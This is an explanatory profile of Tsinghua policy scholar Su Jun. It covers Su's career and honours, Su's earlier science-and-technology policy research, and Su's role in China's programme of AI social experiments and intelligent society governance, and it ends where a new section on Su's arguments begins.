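# Su Jun: from science and technology policy to AI governance at Tsinghua University

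## Who is Su Jun, and what posts has Su held?

Su Jun (苏竣; Su is the family name) is a Chinese scholar of public policy whose recent work concerns the effects of artificial intelligence on society. Su is a professor in the School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and heads the university's Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (智能社会治理研究院). Su uses "intelligent society" to mean a society in which AI is used everywhere and humans and machine intelligence develop together. Governing such a society includes both using AI tools to govern and managing AI's effects on people, organisations and society. Su worked on science and technology policy for about two decades before turning to this subject. Several academics share the romanised name, but the characters 苏竣 or the Tsinghua affiliation can identify this Su Jun's papers.

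The latest dated account of Su's titles is 肖 (2026), *第五届智能社会发展与治理论坛举办 聚焦人工智能社会治理*, a report on the news site Guangming Online about a forum on the intelligent society that Tsinghua held on 17 October 2026. It introduces Su as professor at SPPM, chair of the school's academic committee and head of the institute. At a Chinese university, an academic committee is a group of professors that handles scholarly matters such as standards and appointments. Chairing it is a sign of seniority, but the dean runs the school. Su's institute was one of the forum's three hosts, so the wording of the titles probably came from Su or the institute.

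Most readers interested in AI governance will come across Su through a proposal from spring 2019, when Su and nine other scholars publicly called for China to carry out "AI social experiments". These are long-running empirical studies, in real settings, of how the use of AI affects individuals, organisations and society. A team might, for instance, follow schools that adopt an AI tutor and compare them over several years with schools that do not. *智能社会研究* (roughly, "Studies of the Intelligent Society"), a book from the institute, traces the general method to John Dewey's pragmatist philosophy. It favours the method because it lets researchers draw causal conclusions from real social conditions.

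The idea caught on among officials. Wang Qinmin, a former vice-chair of China's top political advisory body, told the 2026 forum that it had gone from an academic proposal to a national programme. By June 2022, a research base under the Ministry of Education had devoted a whole newsletter issue to AI social experiments in education. That issue, 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地（北京）'s *智慧教育资讯* (2022), included a piece by Su on a Chinese approach to the social governance of AI, alongside contributions from Gao Wen, a leading computer scientist, and Xue Lan, the best-known of Su's policy studies colleagues at Tsinghua.

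Su is also listed as an academic member of another Tsinghua body with a confusingly similar name, the Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan directs. The same list includes Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist.

### The school and the job

SPPM was in its 26th year in October 2026, so it started in 2000. It trains master's students in public administration and international development, as well as doctoral students.

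A policy scholar at a school like this does a good deal of work for the state alongside teaching, including background studies for national plans, service on ministry committees and advice to officials. This work can lead to senior posts. Xue Lan, for example, is a counsellor to the State Council (China's cabinet) and chairs the national expert committee on the governance of new-generation AI, according to Schwarzman College's *薛澜*. Su's known committee seats are a level lower, at the Ministry of Education. Such posts give scholars access and some influence over what the government studies, but not the power to decide. They also mean that scholars may end up assessing programmes they helped to start, which is relevant to the social experiments.

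Su's first field was science and technology policy, a term for both what governments do to fund, steer and regulate research and new technology, and the academic study of it. In a review of a Chinese introduction to the field, 林 quotes a more formal definition from UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, which defines the policy as the sum of the organisations, institutions and lines of action that a country or region sets up to strengthen its scientific and technological potential, reach its overall development goals and raise its standing. 林 adds that the study of such policy in China grew out of the "science of science" (科学学), the study of research itself, and borrows freely from political science, sociology, economics and management.

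### From Xi'an to Tsinghua

Su has a doctorate from Xi'an Jiaotong University, in north-west China. The staff page of Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management and a longer profile, Tsinghua University's *Su Jun* (2020), both list the doctorate, but not its field, its year or any earlier degree.

The date Su arrived at Tsinghua is also missing. The fullest account of Su's career, Tsinghua University's *SU Jun*, is undated but ends with a list of prizes, most of them with years. The earliest is a first prize in 1998 from a Tsinghua scheme for excellent young teachers, so Su was already teaching at the university two years before SPPM existed and must have started in another part of it. Xue Lan, by comparison, came to Tsinghua in 1996 from a post in the United States and joined the new school's leadership in 2000. The dates of Su's move to SPPM and promotions to associate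 and full professor are not public.

Su's next two dated honours came from outside the university. In 2001 the city of Beijing picked Su for a programme to train a hundred specialists in social science theory. In 2004 Su won an award for a major contribution to the strategic research behind the national outline for medium- and long-term science and technology development, which covered 2006 to 2020. The plan began two years after the award, so Su's part was in the preparatory studies. The award is the earliest dated evidence of Su working on national policy, and it fits the usual pattern of governments consulting university researchers before writing a plan.

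By the time of these profiles, Su was teaching postgraduate courses in policy analysis, policy design and evaluation, and innovation theory. Su had also led research projects with money from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, and written a textbook on science and technology policy that other universities use.

### Harvard and Tufts

Su was once a visiting scholar at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, and studied public policy there under Lewis Branscomb. An author's note in The Portobello Bookshop's *Megan Jones* describes Branscomb as a professor of public policy and corporate management at the Kennedy School and director of the centre's programme on science, technology and public policy. Belfer Center's *Our Mission & History* describes science and technology policy as the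 means of guiding and managing the whole scientific enterprise, with examples from renewable energy to cybersecurity.

Tsinghua University does not say what year the visit took place or how long it lasted, so it may have come before or after the 2004 award.

Su then held two part-time posts in the United States, one at Harvard's Kennedy School and one at the Fletcher School, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University. One profile lists Su as a "part-time fellow" at Harvard and the other as a "part-time researcher", which look like two translations of the same Chinese title. Su also chaired the Chinese side of a series of Harvard–Tsinghua workshops on low-carbon development and public policy, and Su's research fields include energy innovation policy. The American ties were therefore at least partly about energy and climate, and neither profile connects them with AI. Both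 profiles come from Tsinghua, and neither gives start or end dates for the American posts.

### Posts at Tsinghua and on ministry committees

The administrative post that best represents Su's earlier career is director of the Center for Science, Technology and Education Policy (科教政策研究中心). The centre held a meeting for its 20th anniversary at the October 2026 forum, so it dates from 2006. The May 2020 profile lists Su as director, but no source says when Su took the post. The centre co-hosted the 2026 forum with Su's institute, so it evidently continued after Su moved into AI, though 肖 does not list its directorship among Su's titles.

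Su was also deputy director of Tsinghua's China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, where Xue Lan is director. In May 2020 Su was director of a Tsinghua think tank centre that was still "in preparation". An undated page from Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management lists Su as director of the "Center of Tsinghua Think Tanks" without those words, so the centre seems to have opened since then.

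That page introduces an "Institute for Intelligent Society" within SPPM, with Su as president and a team of more than 30 scholars, postdoctoral fellows and doctoral candidates. This seems to be the Institute for Intelligent Society Governance under a shorter English name. But Tsinghua University (2024) opens with the same description of a different body, a joint institute that Tsinghua runs with the computing company Range, and the joint institute was a separate host of the 2026 forum. Either the staff reused one English text for two institutes, or the presidency on the page belongs to the joint one. Either way, the Chinese title from October 2026 confirms that Su heads the governance institute.

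Outside the university, Su held two positions under the Ministry of Education. Su was deputy director of the steering committee for teaching in public administration, which advises on how universities across the country teach the subject. Su was also a member of the "Management Department" of the ministry's science and technology commission. The Chinese word translated as "department" in such titles normally means a disciplinary panel, so Su most likely sat with other management scholars and did not administer the commission.

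The profile dated 20 May 2020 omits the Institute for Intelligent Society Governance, which Tsinghua founded in 2019. The undated profile lists nearly the same posts, also omits the institute, and includes no award later than 2015. Both profiles probably come from a version written between 2015 and 2019 and reposted with little revision. If so, May 2020 is when Tsinghua put the list online, and a few of the posts may already have lapsed by then.

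| Post | What the dates establish | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher at Tsinghua | On the staff by 1998 | Current |
| Professor at SPPM | By May 2020; promotion undated | Current |
| Chair of SPPM's academic committee | October 2026; start undated | Current |
| Head of the Institute for Intelligent Society Governance | Institute dates from 2019; Su's start undated | Current |
| Director, Center for Science, Technology and Education Policy | Centre dates from 2006; Su on the May 2020 profile | Unclear |
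| Deputy director, China Institute for Science and Technology Policy | On the May 2020 profile | Unclear |
| Director, Tsinghua think tank centre | "In preparation" in May 2020; open on a later, undated page | Unclear |
| Two Ministry of Education committees | On the May 2020 profile | Unclear |
| Visiting scholar, Belfer Center | Before May 2020 | Past |
| Part-time posts at Harvard and Tufts | On the May 2020 profile | Unclear |

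### Honours

Su's most important title is the Cheung Kong professorship (长江学者特聘教授). The Ministry of Education set up the Cheung Kong Scholars Programme in 1998, with money from the foundation of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, to help Chinese universities attract and keep leading scholars. The professorship is among the highest distinctions a university academic in China can hold, and Xue Lan has one too. Su is a "specially-appointed professor of the Cheung Kong Scholars Programme" in one English profile and a "distinguished professor of the Ministry of Education" in the other. Both titles refer to the same honour, and the second does not mean that Su works for the ministry. Neither profile includes the year Su received it.

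Su also receives the State Council special allowance, a modest stipend that the central government has given since the early 1990s to specialists it considers outstanding. It is valued for the recognition rather than the money. Su also has a place in a national talent scheme, with the title of young or middle-aged expert. This is a similar honor, and its year is not given either.

In 2006 Su won a third prize in the national awards for education research and a first prize for teaching at Tsinghua. Su also won second prizes in 2009 and 2015 in the awards for humanities and social science research at Chinese universities. Tsinghua named Su an "advanced worker" in 2012 and an excellent Party member in another year, so Su belongs to the Communist Party, as many senior academics at Chinese state universities do. All the dated honours fall between 1998 and 2015. Su was therefore known in China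 for science and technology policy well before the call for AI social experiments, and none of these prizes was for the AI work.

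## What did Su study before AI?

Before turning to AI, Su mostly studied how the Chinese government tries to make the country stronger in science and technology. The research covered how officials make policy, energy, and universities. Su did nearly all of it in teams, as second author on four of the main English-language papers and last of six authors on a fifth, so it is hard to tell which ideas were Su's own.

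A reference book, *Catalogue Guide to the Science and Technology Policy of China (1949–2010)*, links those papers, signed Jun Su, to the Tsinghua professor. Tsinghua University lists it among Su's works, and one of the papers cites it as a book by Su and Huang Cui. Huang is first author on three of the papers, and Peng Ru, another regular co-author, connects those three to the other two.

### Sixty years of policy documents

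The catalogue is useful because no single body makes China's science and technology policy. The State Council, the science ministry, the finance ministry and others issue plans, regulations and notices, sometimes jointly. Su's textbook, 公共科技政策导论 (*Public Policy for Science and Technology: An Introduction*), reached its second edition in 2021, two years after the call for AI social experiments, so Su evidently kept working on science and technology policy while studying AI.

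In *A bibliometric study of China's science and technology policies*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2014) analyzed 4,707 policies from GDIS, a database at Tsinghua, using methods that librarians and sociologists normally use on scientific papers. One was co-word analysis, which counts how often two terms appear in the same document. If "technology transfer" and "tax relief" often appear together, for example, they probably belong to one policy theme, and a map of many such pairs gives a picture of what the government was working on. The team also mapped which agencies collaborated, and used citations between policies to measure each policy's influence.

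Huang and colleagues found that the policies concentrated on applied research and industrialisation, with much less on basic research (work aimed at understanding, with no immediate use in mind). More agencies had become involved in making policy over the years, but they were not collaborating significantly more. A policy's influence depended on the rank of the agency that drafted it.

Citations between policies may measure authority more than usefulness, because a junior office has good reason to cite its superiors whether or not their policy is any good. The finding about rank would still be useful, since it would mean that a well-designed policy from a low-ranking agency has little chance of spreading unless somebody senior adopts it.

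In a short companion paper, *Basic research is overshadowed by applied research in China*, Huang, Su, Xie and colleagues (2014) divided the 4,707 policies into five phases that follow the reforms of the country's science system. They concluded that applied research had dominated for decades, but that policy was leaning more towards basic research and the gap was shrinking. Documents are an imperfect guide to priorities, though. A minor notice counts as much as a fifteen-year plan unless researchers weight the two differently, and even a weighted count doesn't show how much money followed.

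### Who decides what energy research to fund?

Su's energy papers are about what happened after the government set its priorities. *The Evolution of China's National Energy RD&D Programs* (Zhi, Su and colleagues, 2013), which concerns the role of scientists in government decisions, is probably the most relevant to Su's later career. RD&D stands for research, development and demonstration, where demonstration means a first full-scale trial of a technology. The paper covers the three largest national research programmes of the reform period that began in 1978. Gong Guan, which roughly means "tackling key problems", dates from the early 1980s and supported technology for industry. The 863 Programme, named after March 1986, funded high technology, and the 973 Programme, named after March 1997, funded basic research.

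Zhi and colleagues measured the programmes' inputs and outputs, read the available documents, and interviewed officials, scientists and other decision makers. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the researchers brought a set list of topics but let the conversation go beyond it. They also did a case study of coal, which supplies most of China's energy.

They concluded that political leaders set the strategic priorities, which the programmes then turned into results by "using scientists as inputs or policy tools". Scientists' part in the decisions had shrunk because national strategy periodically shifted towards getting technology to market, and because the way the state managed the programmes left little tolerance for risk. An official who has to answer for failed projects will tend to choose safe ones over a scientist's promising but uncertain idea.

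How reliable this is depends a good deal on the interviews. Scientists have an interest in saying that officials should listen to them more, although the team also interviewed officials. Coal has a large established industry, so it may also differ from newer fields. Still, the emphasis on commercial use matches what the policy documents showed, and the two papers used quite different evidence and shared only one author, Su.

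In *Government funded renewable energy innovation in China*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2012) used data up to 2008 and found that national science and technology programmes were the main channel for innovation in renewable energy. So who steered those programmes also mattered for wind and solar power.

### The wind turbine study

Su and several of the same co-authors also studied the growth of China's wind power industry. In *Behind the Development of Technology*, Ru, Zhi and colleagues (2012) describe Chinese turbine makers as starting with imitation, moving on to cooperative innovation, and then aiming for "indigenous" innovation, meaning technology they develop themselves. In their account, government policy drove both this progression and the growth of the market.

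The paper is also the clearest example in Su's earlier work of how policy instruments (the particular tools a government uses, such as grants, standards or purchase guarantees) change as an industry matures. Ru and colleagues put the government's priorities in this order:

1. build a foundation for technological innovation;
2. encourage the transfer of technology;
3. strengthen local research and manufacturing;
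4. enlarge the domestic market;
5. create an open environment for global competition and lasting growth of the market.

The order makes sense, since a big home market does little for local manufacturers that cannot yet build a turbine. But one industry is not enough evidence that policy caused the progress. Chinese manufacturers might have moved from copying to designing anyway as they gained experience, and wind power was expanding in many countries at the time. A stronger test would compare wind with a similar industry under different policies, or compare provinces that introduced the same policy at different times.

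Other economists have used market data and patents to dispute the more optimistic claims about innovation in China's wind industry. Ru and colleagues were fairly cautious themselves. They wrote that China's capacity for innovation was still limited and presented indigenous innovation as a goal of the industry.

### The Harvard–Tsinghua workshops

Su's Center for Science, Technology and Education Policy also ran yearly low-carbon workshops with the Harvard Kennedy School's Environment and Natural Resources Program. The fourth was held in 2017 and the fifth in 2018, so the series probably began in 2014.

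*Harvard-Tsinghua Workshop on Market Mechanisms to Achieve a Low-Carbon Future for China* (Lee, Howell and colleagues, October 2014) covers a workshop on policies such as carbon taxes and tradable emission permits. Most participants thought these market mechanisms could do a great deal to cut China's emissions, but they disagreed considerably about how to design them. Other meetings took up technology innovation and local low-carbon initiatives. The fourth, at Tsinghua on 1–2 June 2017, began with the scale of the climate problem and went on to particular options such as renewable and nuclear energy (Belfer Center, *Foundations of Decarbonization in China*).

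The fifth took place on 7 June 2018, a year after the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. Participants discussed electricity systems, policies to promote renewable power, and electric vehicles. The Belfer Center's *Post-Workshop Summary* reported that China's coal consumption fell from the equivalent of 2.81 billion tonnes of standard coal in 2013 to 2.71 billion in 2017, while its supply of non-fossil energy grew by 11.2% a year from 2012 to 2017. The summary called it very likely that China's carbon emissions would peak before 2030.

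They also argued that governments should judge a climate policy by the options it creates for later decades as well as the emissions it cuts now. With the two governments at odds, they suggested that scholars work with cities, companies and universities, and develop and evaluate policies so that these would be ready when a political opportunity arose.

The summaries combine the arguments of all the participants, so they don't reliably show Su's own opinions. They do show what Su's centre was working on. Less than a year before the spring 2019 call for AI social experiments, it was still co-hosting a meeting on power grids and electric cars.

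### Universities and their companies

Universities were Su's other long-standing subject. Su co-wrote a book on basic research at universities, another on their international cooperation in science, and *A Study of Knowledge-Based Innovation and Technology Spin-offs in Chinese Universities*. Chinese universities often owned their spin-offs, the companies that grew out of their research. This brought in money and put inventions into use, but it also exposed the universities to business losses and drew staff away from research and teaching. Tsinghua University lists these books without their dates or conclusions.

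Su and Xue Eryong set out a plan to make China a "strong nation in higher education" in *加快迈向高等教育强国的步伐* ("Speeding up the move towards a strong higher-education nation"). They probably wrote it around 2009 or 2010, since its newest sources date from 2009 and the plan's first stage starts in 2010. They compared China with the G8 countries, Australia and the averages for groups of rich countries, chose five thresholds that a strong nation should meet, and forecast when China would reach each one.

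| Measure | Threshold | China at the start | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross enrolment in higher education | 65% | 23.3% | 2039 |
| Public spending on higher education, share of GDP | 1% | 0.62% | 2025 |
| Foreign students, share of all students | 3% | 0.3% | 2027 |
| Adults aged 25–64 with higher education | 30% | 11% | 2035 |
| Full-time university teachers with a doctorate | 65% | 11.21% | 2042 |

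Gross enrolment here means the number of students of any age divided by the number of people aged 18 to 22.

Su and Xue used some judgement in setting the thresholds. Foreign students made up about 8% of students in the G8 on average and 9.6% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but they set the threshold at 3%, close to the American figure of 3.3%. They reasoned that a percentage understates how international a very large university system is, a fair point that also applies to China. They based the threshold for teachers with doctorates on American data alone. Their definition of a "strong nation" therefore relied to a fair extent on how closely a country's universities resembled those of the United States.

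Su and Xue's enrolment forecasts lie on a straight line, although the two refer to "multiple scenarios". China's enrolment rate was 23% in 2007 and had been rising by about 1.3 percentage points a year, and 32 more years at that pace gives 23 + (32 × 1.3) = 64.6%, exactly their figure for 2039. The same line gives 39.9% for 2020, far below the 54.4% that the Ministry of Education later reported. Their forecast for the share of teachers with doctorates was well above the trend. That share had been growing by about 0.66 points a year, which would bring it to roughly 34% by 2042, only about half of what they predicted. Their recommendation that universities generally require a doctorate of new teachers may account for some of the difference.

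Su and Xue proposed three stages: reform until 2020, a push to reach the thresholds by 2040, and consolidation until 2050. They wanted the government to include the proposal in the national education plan it was then drafting. The ministry's distribution list for the paper runs from the members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, through central ministries and provincial governments to universities and news organisations. Few policy scholars anywhere have such a direct route to the top of government, though the list doesn't show whether the leaders read the paper or acted on it.

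### The national science plan and the *Nature* article

Su's official profiles list a 2004 award for preparatory research on China's national science and technology plan for 2006–2020. The plan's targets for 2020, as Su and Xue later quoted them, included raising research spending from 1.35% to 2.5% of GDP and reducing China's dependence on foreign technology to below 30%. Tsinghua University does not name a topic or report for Su's part in the research, so there is no basis for crediting Su with any particular target or programme in the plan.

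The other is an article in *Nature*. Both of Tsinghua University's longer profiles name *Nature* among the international journals that have published Su, but neither gives a title or a year, and the article remains unidentified. It could be a short piece on policy, since *Nature* prints letters and commentary as well as research papers.

### What carried over into the AI work

Su's papers on policy documents and energy came out years before the 2019 call for AI social experiments, so they could not have mentioned any link to it. The book from Su's institute traces the experimental method to Dewey's philosophy rather than to this earlier research. Any continuity between the earlier research and the AI experiments is therefore an inference.

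The strongest link between Su's earlier work and his AI research is probably large-scale evidence collection. Huang and Su catalogued six decades of policy, and their team worked with thousands of documents. Social experiments take similar patience. The paper on energy programmes combined statistics, interviews and a case study, an approach that would also suit a study of AI in a school or hospital.

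Su also seems to have approached the government in a similar way before his AI work. The higher-education paper divided a national goal into stages and offered the result to officials while they were drafting a plan. The 2019 call also proposed that China do something on a large scale, and officials took it up. An interest in local trials may have come partly from climate policy, since one of the Harvard–Tsinghua workshops was about local low-carbon initiatives, but the evidence is thin.

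No statement from Su links the social experiments to the finding that scientists had lost influence over national programmes. The experiments could be read as a response to it, because they give researchers a regular part in making policy.

The AI work also broke with Su's earlier research in both subject and method. The earlier research was about how a country acquires new technology, while the AI work is about how a technology affects the people who live with it. Su's teams had worked from documents, statistics and interviews about decisions that officials had already made. The earlier papers include no study that followed people through a change as it happened, or compared them with a group that the change had not reached.

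## How did Su come to lead work on AI's social effects?

The first public sign of Su's move into AI was a call by ten scholars in spring 2019 for AI social experiments. By the end of 2021, the Chinese government had named 92 sites for such experiments and included a project for them in a national plan, and Su headed an expert group on the work. Tsinghua and its guests describe this as an academic proposal that became national policy. The order of events fits their account, but China's leaders had asked for research on AI's social effects before the call.

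### Who made the 2019 call?

In *智能社会研究*, Su's team writes that "one of the authors" organised nine other scholars to issue the call, without naming any of the ten. The organiser was almost certainly Su. A Tsinghua University profile of Hao Sun, a researcher at the institute, lists the book's editors as Su and a colleague, Zhou C. In 2021 Su was the sole author of a two-page journal article whose title repeats the call's slogan: carry out AI social experiments, and explore a Chinese path for governing an intelligent society.

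The other nine are harder to identify. According to 肖, Wang Qinmin told the October 2026 forum that the proposal came from academicians (members of China's national academies), professors and other experts at Tsinghua and elsewhere. In a December 2019 newspaper article, later reprinted by 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地（北京）, Su and Huang Cui credited scholars at Tsinghua, Zhejiang University and other institutions, who had drawn on computer science, sociology, psychology and medicine. Huang, Su's co-author on the policy catalogue, was a professor at Zhejiang by then and may well have signed.

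Su and Huang called the proposal a "policy recommendation", while the later book describes it as an appeal to the whole of society. Both descriptions may be right, because Chinese academics often send advice to officials and also publish a version of it.

### The science ministry and the expert group

In August 2019, a few months after the call, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued guidance on AI pilot zones, which are places for trying out AI technology and policies. The ministry made AI social experiments one of the zones' tasks and wanted the research to draw on several disciplines.

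The ministry planned about 20 pilot zones by 2023 and had set up 11 by March 2020, according to CSET's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET notes that the ministry kept the same target when it revised the guidance that September. The zones were to be in cities that already had strong AI resources, such as top universities, national laboratories and leading technology companies. Researchers would find it easier to work there, but the effects of AI adoption in Shenzhen's hospitals may differ from those in a poor inland county.

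On 12 October 2019 Tsinghua hosted the first national conference on AI social experiments, with more than 100 people from universities, companies and government. Su chaired the opening and gave a talk. Li Meng, then vice-minister of science and technology, said the experiments were a long-term observation of society and should be an important part of the pilot zones' work. Li also wanted researchers to plan their staff and resources for the long term and to keep collecting basic data.

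The earliest dated evidence of Su's national role is Nankai University's *Expert Seminar on Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Experimental Area Social Experiment* (2020), which covers a meeting on 17 August 2020 and identifies Su as leader of the "overall expert group" for the national AI social experiment. Su spoke about methods, and the meeting formally launched the experiments in Tianjin's pilot zone. Gong Ke, president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, urged the group to treat the work as a scientific experiment and follow a scientific plan.

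By June 2021 Su headed a national expert group on social experiments under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, with Huang as deputy head. Su's 2020 title used the science ministry's phrase "new generation artificial intelligence", so there may have been two groups, or a single group that moved to the CAC when it took over. In June 2021 Su also helped train about 30 staff from six institutions that the Ministry of Education had picked to run experiments. Two days later Huang taught on a second course, for more than 100 officials, head teachers and teachers from ten regions.

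### The 92 experimental bases

In May 2021 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the Ministry of Education and five other departments invited applications for "national experimental bases for intelligent society governance". The list they published in September had 10 comprehensive bases, which work on several subjects within one city or district, and 82 specialised bases, which each cover a single field such as education, health, elderly care or sport.

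Every applicant needed three kinds of partner: a supplier of AI technology, an organisation that would use it, and a research team that could analyse the data and help write policies and standards. By 2025 the departments wanted the bases to produce standards, new rules and model sites as well as research findings. This may have skewed the research, since a site that hopes to become a national model has less reason to report that its AI system did harm.

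Of the 19 education bases, 11 were universities or colleges, among them Tsinghua and Zhejiang. Su and Huang led the national expert group while their own universities ran bases, so neither was a neutral judge of the programme, although no source says the group helped choose the sites.

The work varied a great deal. In March 2022 Peking University's education base ran an online workshop in which more than 200 teachers learned to write research narratives about their experience of AI in teaching. Beijing Normal University, one of the education ministry's six institutions, tested 100 education apps through three months of user trials at two schools and automated checks by software testers. Both projects could be useful to schools, but neither looks much like the long-running study of social effects that Su had proposed, so people seem to have used the label "social experiment" fairly loosely.

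### The December 2021 plan

In December 2021, the Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a senior Party body, included the experiments in its national informatization plan for 2021 to 2025 as an "AI social governance experiment project". The project covered six fields.

| Field | What the commission wanted researchers to study |
|---|---|
| Medicine | How well AI works in diagnosis, medical robots, public health and drug development; its effects on patients and medical staff; privacy and ethics in disease control |
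| City management | Effects on administrative efficiency, city services, traffic and residents' satisfaction |
| Elderly care | Whether AI use goes along with happier older people and better services; effects on care work |
| Environment | How AI-based environmental management and supervision could work; effects on privacy and data security |
| Education | Effects on teaching and on students, and the wider effects on society |
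| Risk prevention | Whether AI, together with satellites, video surveillance and sensors, can spot accidents and disasters earlier |

The commission also wanted a research platform that would gather data on society and run very large simulations of it.

Only some of this is research on how AI affects people. The elderly care experiments come close to the 2019 proposal because they are about older people's happiness and their carers' work. The risk experiments mostly test whether AI makes the state's warning systems more effective. Su's definition of intelligent society governance covers both kinds of work, which probably made the idea easier for officials to adopt. That breadth also makes the number of bases or projects a poor measure of how much research China has done on AI's harms.

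### The institute and its company partner

Su's team writes that Tsinghua founded the Institute for Intelligent Society Governance in 2019 and appointed two co-chairs of its advisory committee: Gu Binglin, a former president of the university, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science. Both had spoken at the October 2019 conference.

The institute's founding year is uncertain. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua launches Institute for Intelligent Society Governance* is undated, and ICANNWiki's *Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (Tsinghua University)* gives 2021. Su's byline in December 2019 listed Tsinghua's think tank centre, which had also organised the October conference, but not the institute. Perhaps the university approved the institute in 2019 and launched it later. The date matters a little because a 2021 start would put its founding well after the science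 ministry adopted the experiments.

Hao Sun's profile gives some idea of the institute's work. Sun worked on two completed state-funded projects, one using social experiments to study AI's overall effects and the other on the ethics, evaluation and standardisation of such experiments. Sun has also sent more than ten policy reports to central Party and government bodies. Su co-wrote seven of the eleven journal articles Sun lists, and five of those seven are about online games, including their effects on teenagers' mental health and educational expectations. The institute's research therefore also covers digital technology that long predates the current wave of AI.

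Su also leads a joint institute with the data-centre company Runze, which some English pages call Range. Tsinghua University's *Joint Institute for Intelligent Society* (2024) lists two main aims, which are to develop standards for assessing the social effects of intelligent technology and to speed up the development and responsible use of general AI. Zhou Chaonan chairs both the company and the joint institute's management committee. A data-centre company earns more as AI use grows, so Runze has a commercial interest in the second aim and possibly in the findings of research under the first. Tsinghua does not say how much Runze contributes or who controls the findings.

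### Taking the idea abroad

Su's group has presented its work every year since 2022 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. According to the forum, the CAC organised the 2022 session, and Su's institute and Su's older policy research centre hosted it. Su's team writes that the UN set up events on the intelligent society for four years running and invited the team to organise them, which overstates the UN's role.

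Seven speakers from China, the United States and Britain took part, including Su, Huang and John Hopcroft, a Turing Award winner at Cornell University. Su recommended long-running experiments across many fields and disciplines. Simon Marvin, who studies cities at the universities of Sheffield and Sydney, wanted more attention to AI in urban planning and infrastructure. The panel called for a global academic alliance, an international fund and a platform for sharing data from AI social experiments. The organisers supplied the record of the session, which may be why it contains a lot of agreement and no criticism of the Chinese programme.

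The next year's Internet Governance Forum proposal, *Intelligent Society Governance Based on Experimentalism*, was more open to foreign experience. It invited speakers to compare policy trials across countries and discuss how governments could revise their rules based on the results. Su calls this idea experimentalist governance.

Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025) summarises Guo Xunhua of Tsinghua as telling the June 2025 meeting that the institute's work on social experiments had led to the 92 national bases.

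### The October 2026 forum

The 2026 forum was the fifth in its series and also served as a training course in social experiments. Li Meng, by then a former vice-minister, returned as a speaker seven years after the first conference.

One of two new projects at the forum was a "virtual teaching and research office" for intelligent society governance, under the Ministry of Education. Lecturers at different universities use this kind of online network to prepare courses together. More than 30 representatives of institutions around the country joined the launch. The institute has also already published a textbook, so Su's subject now has some of the things an academic discipline usually has.

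The other was a social experiment on AI agents that serve people. These are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as booking a trip or dealing with paperwork. Gu praised the experiment as one of the institute's achievements, but Zhou said Runze and Tsinghua would carry it out, so it was probably at an early stage. Neither said how many people would take part or what the researchers would measure. The subject is timely, since companies were selling such agents to the public by late 2026.

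### Did an academic proposal become national policy?

Like Wang, Su told the forum that it did, and there is decent evidence for some influence. The ministry issued its guidance within months of the call and proposed the same unusual method. Its vice-minister then spoke at Su's conference, and within a year Su was leading a national expert group. Officials probably would not have picked Su for that job if they had thought the proposal unimportant.

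The guidance also resembles Su and Huang's wording. They wanted experiments that were "long-cycle, wide-field and multidisciplinary", and the ministry asked for research that was long-cycle and interdisciplinary. But their article came out four months after the guidance, so the similarity doesn't show who borrowed from whom.

The bigger problem for Tsinghua's account is that before the call, in October 2018, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that China should bring several disciplines together to study the legal, ethical and social problems of AI. Su and Huang quoted that passage in their academic paper on social experiments. The scholars were thus answering a request from the top of the Party, and they seem to have added a method for carrying it out.

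Li Meng gave a different account outside Tsinghua. On 31 October 2019, less than three weeks after Su's conference, Li told an AI meeting in Beijing that the pilot zones would run technology demonstrations, policy trials and social experiments. According to 环球网's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), Li presented these as part of carrying out the State Council's 2017 AI plan and did not mention the scholars. Li, as a minister, and Tsinghua both have reasons to credit their own institutions, so neither account is conclusive.

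Later sources from elsewhere confirm that the idea spread, although its wide use does not rule out several origins. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, describes AI social experiments as a core method of the national bases and a basic tool for writing standards. *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* (2025), a set of Chinese standardisation guidelines, uses "intelligent society" in its title and sorts AI's uses into micro, middle and macro levels, much like the 2019 guidance's division into individuals, organisations and society.

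Most probably, the government already wanted research on AI's social effects, and Su's group gave it a concrete way to do that research, then helped run the programme. This was a real contribution, but smaller than the one Tsinghua describes. Guo claims more about the 92 bases than the evidence supports, since eight government departments created them and the institute may have been very new at the time.

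Su's team makes a similar claim about the term "intelligent society", writing that the 2019 call was the first formal statement of the concept in their sense. The term is older. The State Council's plan of July 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), made building a "safe and convenient intelligent society" one of its main tasks, and Japan's government had written of a "super-smart society" in January 2016. Su's team acknowledges both documents in a footnote but says that earlier writers mostly meant using intelligent technology as a tool for governing, whereas the team means a whole new form of society.

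The reply is partly right. Under that heading, the State Council wrote mainly about using AI in public administration, the courts, city management and environmental protection. But elsewhere in the plan it warned that AI could change employment, challenge law and social ethics and invade privacy, and it urged early action to prevent harm. Su's team can reasonably claim to have defined the intelligent society more fully, but government policy already included both the phrase and the worry about AI's social effects two years before the call.

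## What does Su argue about AI and society, and does the argument hold?

Su thinks AI is changing society too deeply for governments to manage it by giving orders, so people will have to work out the rules by trial and error. The fullest version of the argument is in the opening chapter of *智能社会研究*, the book Su edited with Zhou C. The book came out in 2025 or 2026, since the chapter cites research from 2025 and Gu Binglin praised the published book at the October 2026 forum.

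### Why Su expects orders to fail

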